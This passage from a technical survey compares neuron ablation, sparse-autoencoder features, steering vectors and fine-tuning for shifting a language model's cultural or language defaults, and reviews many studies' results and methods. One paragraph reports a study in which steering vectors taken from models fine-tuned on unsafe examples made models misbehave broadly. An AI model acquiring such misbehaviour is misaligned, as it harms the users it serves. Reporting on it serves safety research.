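Of the three tests, the regional knowledge test comes closest to measuring culture, and turning up the right language's neurons raised its score by a point at most. In Gurgurov and colleagues' tests, turning up another language's neurons did less harm and often helped if the two languages were related. Their gentler method of adding to the activation could explain this, but they also used different models and mostly different tests.

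The neurons' contribution is clearer in translation. When a prompt asked Qwen2.5 7B to translate English "into the target language" without naming it, turning up the Indonesian neurons raised the score for translation into Indonesian from 1.1 to 25.0. When the prompt named Indonesian, the score rose only from 21.3 to 23.4. In this model, turning up the neurons mainly made up for the missing instruction, much as Veselovsky and colleagues' steering vectors partly made up for a missing sentence about the user's country. Gemma 2 9B hardly responded to the intervention, scoring 0.5 when the prompt didn't name Indonesian.

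### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

Turning up a neuron strengthens all of its effects, which is a problem if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Models may have many such neurons because they represent more concepts than they have numbers per token. Researchers try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network they train on the activations of one layer while the language model stays frozen.

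The first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features for the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the features:

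$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the features:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The penalty leaves most features at zero on any given token, which is why the code $f$ is called sparse. Some newer versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction one feature adds to the vector.

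Suppose the stream had only two numbers but had to represent three topics, with chess as (1, 0), tax as (0, 1) and Iran as (0.71, 0.71). A text about Iran might produce the vector (2, 2). The autoencoder could rebuild this vector from chess at 2 and tax at 2, a total activation of 4, or from Iran alone at about 2.8. The penalty favours Iran alone because the total activation is lower, even though neither number in the stream responds only to Iran.

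The separation works only if chess and tax rarely occur together. A text about the tax on chess prizes would also produce (2, 2), and the autoencoder would represent it with the Iran feature.

### Language features turned down and up

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, turned the same features down and up. They adapted LAPE to find 540 features, out of about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, that were each specific to one of 15 languages. They then added a multiple of each feature's direction $d_j$ at every token, for all of a language's features and in every layer where it had any:

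$$h' = h + \alpha\,f_j^{\max}\,d_j$$

Here $f_j^{\max}$ is the feature's highest recorded activation. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive one activates it.

Perplexity rose mostly in the target language when $\alpha$ was −0.2. When $\alpha$ was 0.2, it barely changed in the target language but often rose sharply in the others. This makes sense because steering applies the same shift to every text. Making German less likely does little harm to a Thai text, which was not going to contain German anyway, but making German more likely disrupts it. A text already in German changes little when German becomes more likely. Steering with the English features, however, had little effect on perplexity.

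The features were more selective than neurons. Suppressing a language's neurons had a weaker effect on that language and more spillover onto others.

To test whether the features could also produce a language, Andrylie and colleagues had the model generate 100 texts per language without any prompt. Stronger steering made the target language appear more often but made more of the texts incoherent. In one successful case, the model wrote a short Python program with a message in German and the programming keywords in English.

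Some of these language features also carry cultural content. Two Korean features respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Portuguese one responds to the word "Brazil". Turning up Portuguese features could therefore also make a model's output more Brazilian. Other features match their labels poorly. For example, one labelled Japanese is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

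### Removing cultural features

In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) applied both kinds of test to culture. They used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions covered 14 countries and regions and came from BLEnD, NormAd and two surveys of values and attitudes.

They scored each feature in two ways. If $\mu^C$ is its average activation on prompts that name culture $C$, the scores are

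$$\nu^C = \mu^C - \mu^{\text{other cultures}}, \qquad \Delta^C = \mu^C - \mu^{\text{no culture named}}$$

A high $\nu$ means that the feature responds more strongly to this culture than to others. A high $\Delta$ means that the feature becomes more active when the same questions mention the culture.

In Gemma, removing the ten most active features at layer 23 of 42 lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from about 57% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Removing ten random features made little difference, as did removing features from the first ten layers or the last few. The most sensitive layers, 22 to 26, overlap with those that Veselovsky and colleagues identified in the same model by patching and steering, so results from all three methods place the country's effect on the answer in roughly the same layers.

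What the model lost is less clear. $\Delta$ compares prompts that name the country with prompts that don't, so it may favour features that only pass on the country's name, like the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues had to filter out.

Zou and colleagues argue that the features represent abstract culture because largely the same ones appear when they reword a question or turn it into a fill-in-the-blank sentence. But their sample rewordings keep the country's name, so a feature that represents only the name would pass this test too. They also don't report whether removing a culture's features affects questions about other cultures or unrelated subjects.

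The random control is weaker here than it was for neurons. If 50 of 16,384 features are active on a token, a random set of ten includes an active one only about 3% of the time, so removing the set usually changes nothing. A better control would be ten features that are just as active but respond to the question's topic or format.

Researchers can also remove a feature in two ways, and Zou and colleagues describe both without making clear which produced the results. Setting the feature's activation to zero subtracts only what that feature added. Directional ablation removes everything in the vector that points along the feature's unit direction $\hat{d}$:

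$$h' = h - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d} \cdot h)$$

In the earlier example, a text about chess produces (2, 0) and leaves the Iran feature at zero. Zeroing that feature changes nothing, but removing its direction turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which damages the representation of chess. Directional ablation could therefore lower accuracy by disturbing features that overlap with the cultural ones.

### Steering multiple-choice answers with cultural features

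To steer the models, Zou and colleagues averaged the directions of features that supported a culture, doubled the result, and subtracted the average direction of features that interfered. They applied this vector at layer 25 in Gemma and layer 4 in Llama. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight cultures tested. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the averages printed in the paper don't match those scores.

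| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.3 | 53.4 |
| Prompt that sets the culture | 64.6 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 61.6 | 56.4 |
| Features unrelated to culture | 60.5 | 55.5 |
| Cultural features | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| Prompt and cultural features | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Steering with cultural features clearly beat the unsteered models and the ordinary vector, but it beat the prompt by only 0.4 points in Llama and 2.4 in Gemma. In Llama, it did better than the prompt for Northern Nigeria (62% vs. 56%) but worse for Spain (68% vs. 75%). The steering strength needed tuning for each culture, and Zou and colleagues don't mention using separate questions to tune it, so the real advantage over the prompt could be smaller.

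The gains are surprising because BLEnD's questions name the country, and Al Ghussin and colleagues' vectors barely helped on questions that did so. Zou and colleagues built their vectors from contrasts between cultures instead of languages and used about 50 annotated examples per culture, which may have made the vectors more informative. They also included questions about values and etiquette, so the gains may not all come from factual knowledge.

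Zou and colleagues conclude that cultural features are both necessary and sufficient for cultural answers, but the evidence for sufficiency is much weaker. Removing features lowered Gemma's score by about 26 points, while steering raised it by about 8, and the two experiments used different layers and different rules for choosing features. A direct test would compare removing and strengthening the same ten features in the same layer.

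### Longer texts and rare details

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* tests whether cultural features can change open-ended writing, where no list of options limits what the model can do. The researchers ran the models on 4,334 statements about 22 countries and selected the features whose activations revealed most about which country a statement described. They then averaged these features' activations for each country. If $p^c$ is the list of averages for country $c$, the steering vector is

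$$v^c = W_{\text{dec}}\,(p^c - \bar{p}^{\text{others}})$$

The decoder matrix turns the difference between feature activations into a direction in the residual stream. The researchers added this vector at every layer where they had loaded an autoencoder.

They used the creative tasks from Veselovsky and colleagues' study, such as writing a story about a boy and his kite. When the prompt didn't mention a country, 33% of Gemma 2 9B's texts were closest to the feature pattern for the United States and 27% to the one for the United Kingdom. Two language models compared steered texts with texts from a prompt that included "I am from" and the country's name. The models rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, and the rest were ties. They rated its cultural details rarer in 53% and more common in 17%. Combining the sentence with steering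 did even better, winning 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against the sentence alone.

The comparison favours steering in one respect, because the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each country but made no comparable adjustment to the prompt. They chose the smallest strength at which the steered texts stayed fluent and scored higher for culture than the prompted texts.

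The judges may also have rewarded exotic detail. When asked to review an imaginary gadget, the model steered towards India praised a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a "turmeric-infused aroma", while prompting produced a review of a chai machine. Both texts scored 7 out of 10 for faithfulness, but the cooker scored 6 for rarity and the chai machine 2, though readers from India might well prefer the chai machine. Rare knowledge and invented details could both raise the rarity score, and the study didn't measure stereotyping separately.

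Results varied between countries. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness for Thailand and lost three, but for Egypt it won five and lost 11. When the prompt also named the country, Egypt's record improved to 13 wins and five losses. The researchers say they don't know why, but their list of features suggests a reason. A late-layer feature that responds to Islam is among the top features for both Egypt and Turkey. A vector built largely from such features would push the model towards a region, and the prompt would have to specify the country.

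This could also explain why Veselovsky and colleagues' Turkish vector steered the same model towards the Levant. Another of the top features for Turkey responds to Middle Eastern cuisine. For Russia, the top features are mostly about sanctions and international relations, which would be a poor guide to what Russians eat or celebrate.

The choice of text affects which features researchers find. When the researchers used only an existing collection of statements, all of which named the country, 14% of the features they selected in Gemma 2 2B were in the first layer, where features mostly respond to particular words. After they added generated statements without country names, that share fell to 0.2%. Zou and colleagues could check the same way how much of their result depends on names. This would be especially useful for Llama, where they steered at layer 4.

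### Learning a vector in feature space

These methods compute the vector from average activations. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, instead train it on pairs of answers, one that fits the culture and one that doesn't. The training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, and the reverse when they subtract the vector. The language model and the autoencoder both stay frozen, so the only numbers that change are those in the vector $v$, which has one entry per feature:

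$$h' = \text{Dec}\big(\text{ReLU}(\text{Enc}(h) + \alpha v)\big) + \big(h - \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(h))\big)$$

Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder. The last bracket adds back whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so the model runs exactly as before when $v$ is zero.

Because of the ReLU, the effect of a negative entry in $v$ depends on the input. An entry of −2 lowers a feature's activation from 3 to 1 but leaves an inactive feature at zero. Positive entries raise a feature on every token. When Bounhar and colleagues call the vector sparse, the word describes the space in which they train it, since the training objective has no term that keeps most of the vector's entries at zero.

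Bounhar and colleagues' benchmark covers 15 cultural contexts in five languages. It compares countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco, and includes each question in two versions, one that states the country and one that doesn't. They generated the answers with Google's Gemini and then filtered them. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two versions, which is high only if both accuracies are high. The table shows this score for multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 2B.

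| Method | How researchers obtain the vector | Where it acts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 26.7 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Averaging | Ordinary activations | 37.4 |
| SAS | Averaging | Features | 35.3 |
| BiPO | Training on pairs | Ordinary activations | 30.7 |
| YaPO | Training on pairs | Features | 41.2 |

Using features improved results a lot when Bounhar and colleagues trained the vector, but made them slightly worse when they computed it by averaging. YaPO also learned faster than BiPO. Its training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600.

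YaPO's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On open-ended questions, BiPO scored higher than YaPO in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO did slightly worse than the unsteered model in English. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, BiPO scored 26.5% on Arabic multiple-choice questions, some of which named the country, compared with 25.6% for YaPO and 24.1% for the unsteered model. Bounhar and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either method for that model. YaPO lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average.

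In all five languages, the model steered with YaPO scored higher without the country name than the unsteered model did with it (54.1% compared with 32.7% in Hindi, for example), so YaPO did more than make up for the missing name. The vector might have made existing knowledge easier to use, or it might have captured what right answers tend to look like in this benchmark, such as a style or choice of words typical of Gemini. Testing on questions written by people in each country, or steering with another country's vector, would help to separate these explanations.

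### Dependence on the autoencoder

Features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, so the ten features that Zou and colleagues removed might correspond to 30 in another. They also note that the reconstruction can lose information. A culture could then seem to have no features because the autoencoder represents it badly, and this may be more likely for cultures that are rare in its training text. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English text.

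Testing several autoencoders on the same model would show how much this matters. The study of creative writing used two sizes for Gemma 2 9B and had stronger results with the smaller one. But size alone may not explain the difference, because the larger autoencoders needed too much memory to load for every layer, so the researchers used them to steer at only every fourth layer.

### Activations outside their usual range

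Ablation stops at zero, but researchers can turn a feature up as far as they like. One version of Zou and colleagues' method adds up to five times a feature's highest recorded activation, so a feature already at that level could reach six times its recorded maximum. Later layers may not handle such strong steering reliably, so the result may reveal little about what the feature normally does.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of damage because the model only has to produce a letter. In Bounhar and colleagues' English tests, contrastive activation addition raised multiple-choice accuracy from 35.7% to 46.1% on a mix of questions that did and didn't mention the country. But it lowered the average score on open-ended questions from 6.55 to 3.63 out of 10.

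## Direct comparisons: effect, side effects and durability

None of the studies covered here tests ablation, steering and sparse fine-tuning on the same cultural task. The nearest evidence comes from the few experiments that compare two or more related methods on other tasks, such as making a model answer in a given language. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers usually compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning.

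### Making a model answer in another language

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons, steering vectors, autoencoder features and prompts on one task, making a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as how to deal with stress, each in 32 languages. The researchers ask the model all 2,240 versions for every target language.

They measure success in two ways. Language forcing, $F$, is the share of answers in the target language, according to an automatic classifier. Relevance, $R$, is how well the answers address the question, whatever language they are in. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, and $R$ is the average divided by 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

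$$S = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. One of the weaker methods made Llama use the target language in 48.6% of its answers, but the answers scored only 8.9% for relevance. The harmonic mean for that method is 15.1, while an ordinary average would be 28.8. A method with no effect still scores about 6, because one question in 32 is already in the target language.

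| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English, such as "Respond in German" | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| The same instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Vector from a trained classifier | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Difference of means between autoencoder features | 42.3 | not tested |
| Vector from linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 11.1 |
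| Vector from principal component analysis | 15.1 | 7.1 |

The researchers averaged over languages differently for the two models, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

The neuron method switches off other languages' neurons and also turns up the target language's, so it doesn't test ablation alone.

On average, the difference-of-means vector outperformed every other method in Llama, but in Aya both prompts and the neurons did better. The Aya result doesn't match the abstract's claim that the vector consistently outperformed every other method. With the neurons, Aya used the target language more often than with the vector (91.3% compared with 80.7%), but its answers were less relevant (82.1% compared with 92.1%).

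Prompting may have scored poorly in Llama mainly because of how the prompts were worded. With "Respond in English" added to the question, Llama answered in English only 3.7% of the time, hardly more than the 3.1% it would reach by answering only the English questions in English. With the same instruction, Aya answered in English 89.1% of the time. The researchers tried many layers and strengths for the vectors but only two fixed wordings for the prompts, so a better prompt could change the ranking.

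In Llama, the vector also did much worse than the English instruction for several languages with little text online. It scored 32.9 for Georgian and 15.6 for Maltese, while the instruction scored 80.3 and 68.7. Llama can evidently write some Georgian, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the vector's low score there. Vectors for rarely described countries might have the same weakness, although Veselovsky and colleagues' vector for Bangladesh did best of their five on the five-option test.

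Autoencoder features did much worse than ordinary vectors in this study, whereas Zou and colleagues had found that they worked better for steering cultural answers. This study's researchers suggest that the autoencoders lose information or were trained on too little text in some languages. Autoencoders were also available for only five of Llama's 32 layers.

The best steering strength depended on the layer. With vectors rescaled to length 1, a strength of 1 was enough in early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering in early layers made the text incoherent. The researchers suggest this is because later layers handle language more separately from other functions. A simpler explanation is that the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of the same length is a smaller relative change in later layers.

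### Steering, LoRA and ReFT with ten examples

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of steering against LoRA and ReFT. ReFT (representation fine-tuning) freezes the model's weights and trains a low-rank change to its activations.

Fixed steering adds $\alpha d$ to every activation, where $d$ is a direction of length 1. The new method computes the strength from the activation itself:

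$$h' = h + (c \cdot h + b)\,d$$

The direction $d$ comes from labelled prompts and doesn't change. Training adjusts only the vector $c$ and the number $b$, separately for each layer. If $c \cdot h + b$ is large for a question about emergency numbers and near zero for a request to sort a list, the steering affects only the question. The smallest version of ReFT has the same form but trains $d$ as well.

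The 11 tasks included solving maths problems step by step, translating, and writing in an ornate style, all without being instructed to. Each method had ten example answers per task for training or tuning. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over ten of the tasks.

| Model | Fixed steering | Context-dependent steering | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
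| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

Context-dependent steering came first in the three larger models, though only just ahead of LoRA in Llama 3.1 8B. But both steering methods had an extra 50 to 200 prompts per task, each labelled for whether it contained the target concept. Hsu and colleagues note that such labels are much easier to produce than example answers, but they still provide information that LoRA and ReFT lacked. ReFT had to learn its direction from ten examples.

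Fixed steering worked almost as well as the context-dependent method for making text more positive, scoring 86.0% against 87.5% when averaged over the four models. It did much worse on step-by-step maths, scoring 42.0% against 76.0%. Changing a model's default country may be more like changing the tone of a text, since many answers need a similar adjustment. Matching a country's positions on several values requires an adjustment that varies with the question.

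The improvement may not come entirely from adapting to the input, because the new method also learned how strongly to act in each layer, while fixed steering used the same strength in all of them.

Steering with a trained strength can work quite well even if the direction has nothing to do with the target concept. In Qwen, fixed steering scored 32.0% over all 11 tasks along a random direction and 65.1% along the proper one. With a trained strength that depended on the input, the scores were 72.4% and 86.5%. Researchers who trained the strength of a "Turkey" vector would need a random-direction control before concluding that the vector represents Turkey.

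The directions from labelled prompts can also detect whether a prompt contains the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, their accuracy averaged 95% across layers, compared with 72% for LoRA's directions and 67% for random ones. A developer could perhaps use a cultural direction in the same way to check which country a model is assuming before it answers.

### Steering and fine-tuning in multilingual models

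Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, trained vectors to make a model's activations on non-English prompts more like those on English ones. Their best vectors raised average accuracy on maths questions in other languages from 19.6% to 22.9% in Llama 2 7B and from 32.6% to 38.6% in Aya 23 8B. Translating the questions into English with Google Translate gave 25.0% in Llama 2 and 37.6% in Aya.

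Mahmoud and colleagues also compared steering with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to translate from English, then examined which words its intermediate layers favoured when it processed text in other languages. Both methods shifted the layers towards English words, and the researchers conclude that their effects are similar. However, they give no accuracy for the fine-tuned model, so the experiment can't show which method works better. A similar shift on one internal measure is also weak evidence that the methods work in the same way.

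The vectors lowered scores on English maths questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 32.0% to between 24.8% and 31.6%, depending on the vector's language. Aya's fell from 43.2% to between 34.4% and 42.0%. Vectors for languages whose representations were further from English tended to lower accuracy more. A developer could avoid this loss by applying each vector only to prompts in its own language.

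In the sample answers, the unsteered model answered a Portuguese exam question in Portuguese, but the steered model answered it in English. Accuracy doesn't measure this change. Moving activations towards English might also make a model assume more often that its user is American, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Side effects on other abilities

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of side effects. They tested 23 methods, including prompts, LoRA and supervised fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with up to 500 concepts that were not chosen to represent cultures. For each concept, they generated 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept.

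A judge model scored each new answer from 0 to 2 separately for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Nine other measures covered knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, bias and safety.

The table shows some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model, as changes on the scale from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. LoReFT is a version of ReFT, and A-PSR steers every layer with a strength that depends on the activation. The fine-tuning results cover 13 concepts, and the other results cover 50.

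| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
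| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector had the smallest effect of these methods and did the most damage to fluency. LoRA had more than three times the effect and reduced relevance in English only slightly more than the vector did. In other languages, the vector reduced both relevance and fluency by more than twice as much as in English. This matters for cultural steering because researchers often build a vector from English prompts and apply it to questions in other languages.

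The vector might have done better at a different layer. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, whereas the cultural studies usually searched for the best layer.

No steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without doing more damage across the 11 measures of side effects. In the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points and worsened the other measures by an average of 12% of their range. That average weights a loss of fluency and a change in bias equally, though a developer might not.

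Stronger steering usually brought larger side effects. At low strengths, some vectors slightly improved other scores, but these gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors. They take this as a sign that the model's representations of different concepts overlap. If weak steering had acted like random noise, reversing the vectors would have made little difference.

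Hsu and colleagues also looked for side effects by steering models towards one task and testing them on all 11. Context-dependent steering avoided the severe losses that LoRA and ReFT sometimes caused. General instruction following barely changed under any method, while scores on narrower tasks fell much more. A good score on a broad test is therefore weak evidence that an intervention did no harm. For cultural steering, questions about a neighbouring country could reveal damage that a general knowledge test would miss.

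A vector can also carry over unwanted effects of the training it came from. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took vectors from models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe examples. These vectors caused six open models to misbehave on a wide range of unrelated requests. Vectors from models fine-tuned on safe examples had no comparable effect. A developer who built a cultural vector by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original could likewise copy other changes from the fine-tuning.

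### Durability after further training

Users often train an open model further on their own data. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering survives this training when a developer has written it into the weights. One of the behaviours it targeted was brevity.

They found a direction $d$ for brevity by contrasting prompts that asked for short and long answers. They then strengthened that direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream. For the output column of an MLP neuron, the edit is

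$$w_i' = w_i + a\,(d \cdot w_i)\,d$$

If $d$ is (0, 1) and $a$ is 0.5, the column (1, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.75). The edit therefore amplifies the neuron's existing output along $d$, in proportion to the neuron's activation. Unlike a constant steering vector, it can't create a behaviour if the model has no component for it.

Glass and colleagues measured the average answer length, in tokens, for 300 prompts that asked for a brief reply. They then continued training all the weights, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning with a model that scores answers.

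| Model | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Every model remained brief after reinforcement learning. Training on examples left this brevity intact in the three Llama models, partly reversed it in Qwen and removed it completely in SOLAR.

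Some of the edit's apparent survival could come from the later training. Two Llama models gave even shorter answers after training on examples, which suggests that this training favoured short answers. Training the unedited models on the same examples would test this. For the brevity edit, Glass and colleagues report such a control only for reinforcement learning, where answers averaged 95.9 tokens without the edit and 59.4 with it.

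To check whether training had undone the edit, they measured how strongly the weight matrices wrote along $d$ at each stage:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{\text{trained}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{original}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\|}$$

A value of 0 means the edit's effect along $d$ is fully intact, and 1 means it is gone. For the brevity edit, training on examples never raised $\rho$ above 0.001. SOLAR went back to long answers even though the edit was almost unchanged, so other changes in the weights must have counteracted it. A second behaviour, which the training examples contradicted more directly, returned much more fully, again with the edit nearly intact.

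A change to a model's default country could disappear in the same way. Suppose a developer edits a model to assume that people who write in Turkish are in Turkey, and a company then trains it on translated American support conversations. To find out whether the American default had returned, the company would have to ask the model questions in Turkish that don't name a country, because inspecting the edited weights would not reveal it.

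The study doesn't show whether fine-tuning lasts longer than steering, because none of its models learned brevity through training alone. Steering during a run has the advantage that a developer can compute a new vector after the model changes.

The durability of permanent ablation depends on which weights the developer sets to zero. If only a neuron's output column is zero, the neuron still activates, so later training can give the column new values. If only the up row is zero, training can restore that row. But if both are zero, all the neuron's gradients are zero too, so ordinary gradient descent can't restore it. Other neurons could still take over its function, as other weights seem to have done in SOLAR.

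### The three methods side by side

In this table, "measured" marks experimental results, and "mechanism" marks what follows from how a method works. The measured amounts of data are those researchers used or tried, which may not be the minimum needed.

| | Ablation | Steering with a fixed vector | Sparse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Measured: one study selected neurons from 10 million tokens per culture | Measured: difference-of-means vectors kept much of their effect with only a few examples | Measured for languages: 50 to 200 million tokens, with more text usually helping |
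| Cost at use | Mechanism: a multiplication for each masked neuron, or nothing extra if the zeros are in the weights | Mechanism: one vector addition per token at each steered layer | Mechanism: nothing extra |
| Reversibility | Mechanism: complete, by removing the mask or restoring saved weights | Mechanism: complete, by no longer adding the vector | Mechanism: complete, if the developer kept the original weights or the list of differences |
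| Dependence on the input | Mechanism: the change is proportional to the neuron's activation | Mechanism: none at the steered layer | Mechanism: the change varies with activation, and training can alter which inputs activate a neuron |
| Ability to add knowledge | Mechanism: none | Mechanism: very little, because one vector can't supply a different fact for each question | Measured for languages: better translation and comprehension in many cases; untested for culture neurons |
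| Typical spillover | Measured: about 0.7 points on other cultures with the most selective method, but up to 24.8 points on commonsense questions for culture-general neurons | Measured: less relevant and less fluent text, especially in languages not used to build the vector | Measured for languages: average losses of 0.1 to 3.3 points on general English tests |

The row on input dependence describes only the basic methods. Range-based ablation and context-dependent steering both add a condition that depends on the activations.

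Ostermann and colleagues give similar ratings for steering and fine-tuning, based on published studies, but don't rate ablation. They consider it well established that steering affects only its target, but find the evidence for LoRA mixed. The claim about steering is hard to accept as a general rule, because Yang and colleagues found that their difference-of-means vector damaged fluency far more than LoRA did.

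### What a fair comparison must match

The spillover figures in the table come from different models and tests, so we can't use them to rank the methods. A fair experiment would start with one model and one cultural task, such as asking everyday questions in Turkish that don't name a country and counting how often the model answers for Turkey.

Researchers comparing the methods should use the same examples for each. They could use them to select neurons for ablation, to compute a steering vector, and as training text for sparse fine-tuning. If one method needs extra labels, as steering did in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, they should report results with and without those labels. They should also vary the amount of data, because steering may work better with 50 examples and fine-tuning with 50 million tokens.

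Comparisons also need to give each method, including the baseline prompt, a similar amount of tuning. Testing steering at ten layers and five strengths gives 50 chances of a good score, while a single training run gives only one. Researchers should choose all settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

The size of the change is harder to match across methods. A steering vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, whereas the neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues trained for Afrikaans have about 31.7 million weights, so it would make little sense to match parameter counts. Matching strengths would also make little sense, because the same strength can have little effect in one layer and do damage in another.

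A better approach is to compare side effects at the same level of success. Suppose steering raises the share of Turkish answers from 40% to 60% and lowers the score on a general test by 2 points, while training raises the share to 80% and lowers the score by 3 points. Steering could still be the more harmful method, because strengthening it enough to reach 80% might lower the score by 8 points. Researchers can check this by varying the strength of each method and plotting success against damage, as Yang and colleagues did for steering. They can also scale a trained update, and they can weaken an ablation by reducing each neuron's activation without setting it to zero.

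Tests for side effects should include cases where the intervention ought to do nothing. If the intervention makes Turkey the default context, these could be questions in Turkish that name Germany, questions about neighbouring countries, and requests such as sorting a list. Some questions should come from Turkish speakers who say they live in Berlin, because an intervention that reacts only to the language will get those wrong. The tests also need to include longer answers, since multiple-choice scores can rise while the quality of written answers falls.

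The scoring should count Turkish answers, American answers, answers for other countries and refusals separately. Counting only the drop in American answers would favour ablation, but that drop would not show up at all if only Turkish answers were counted.
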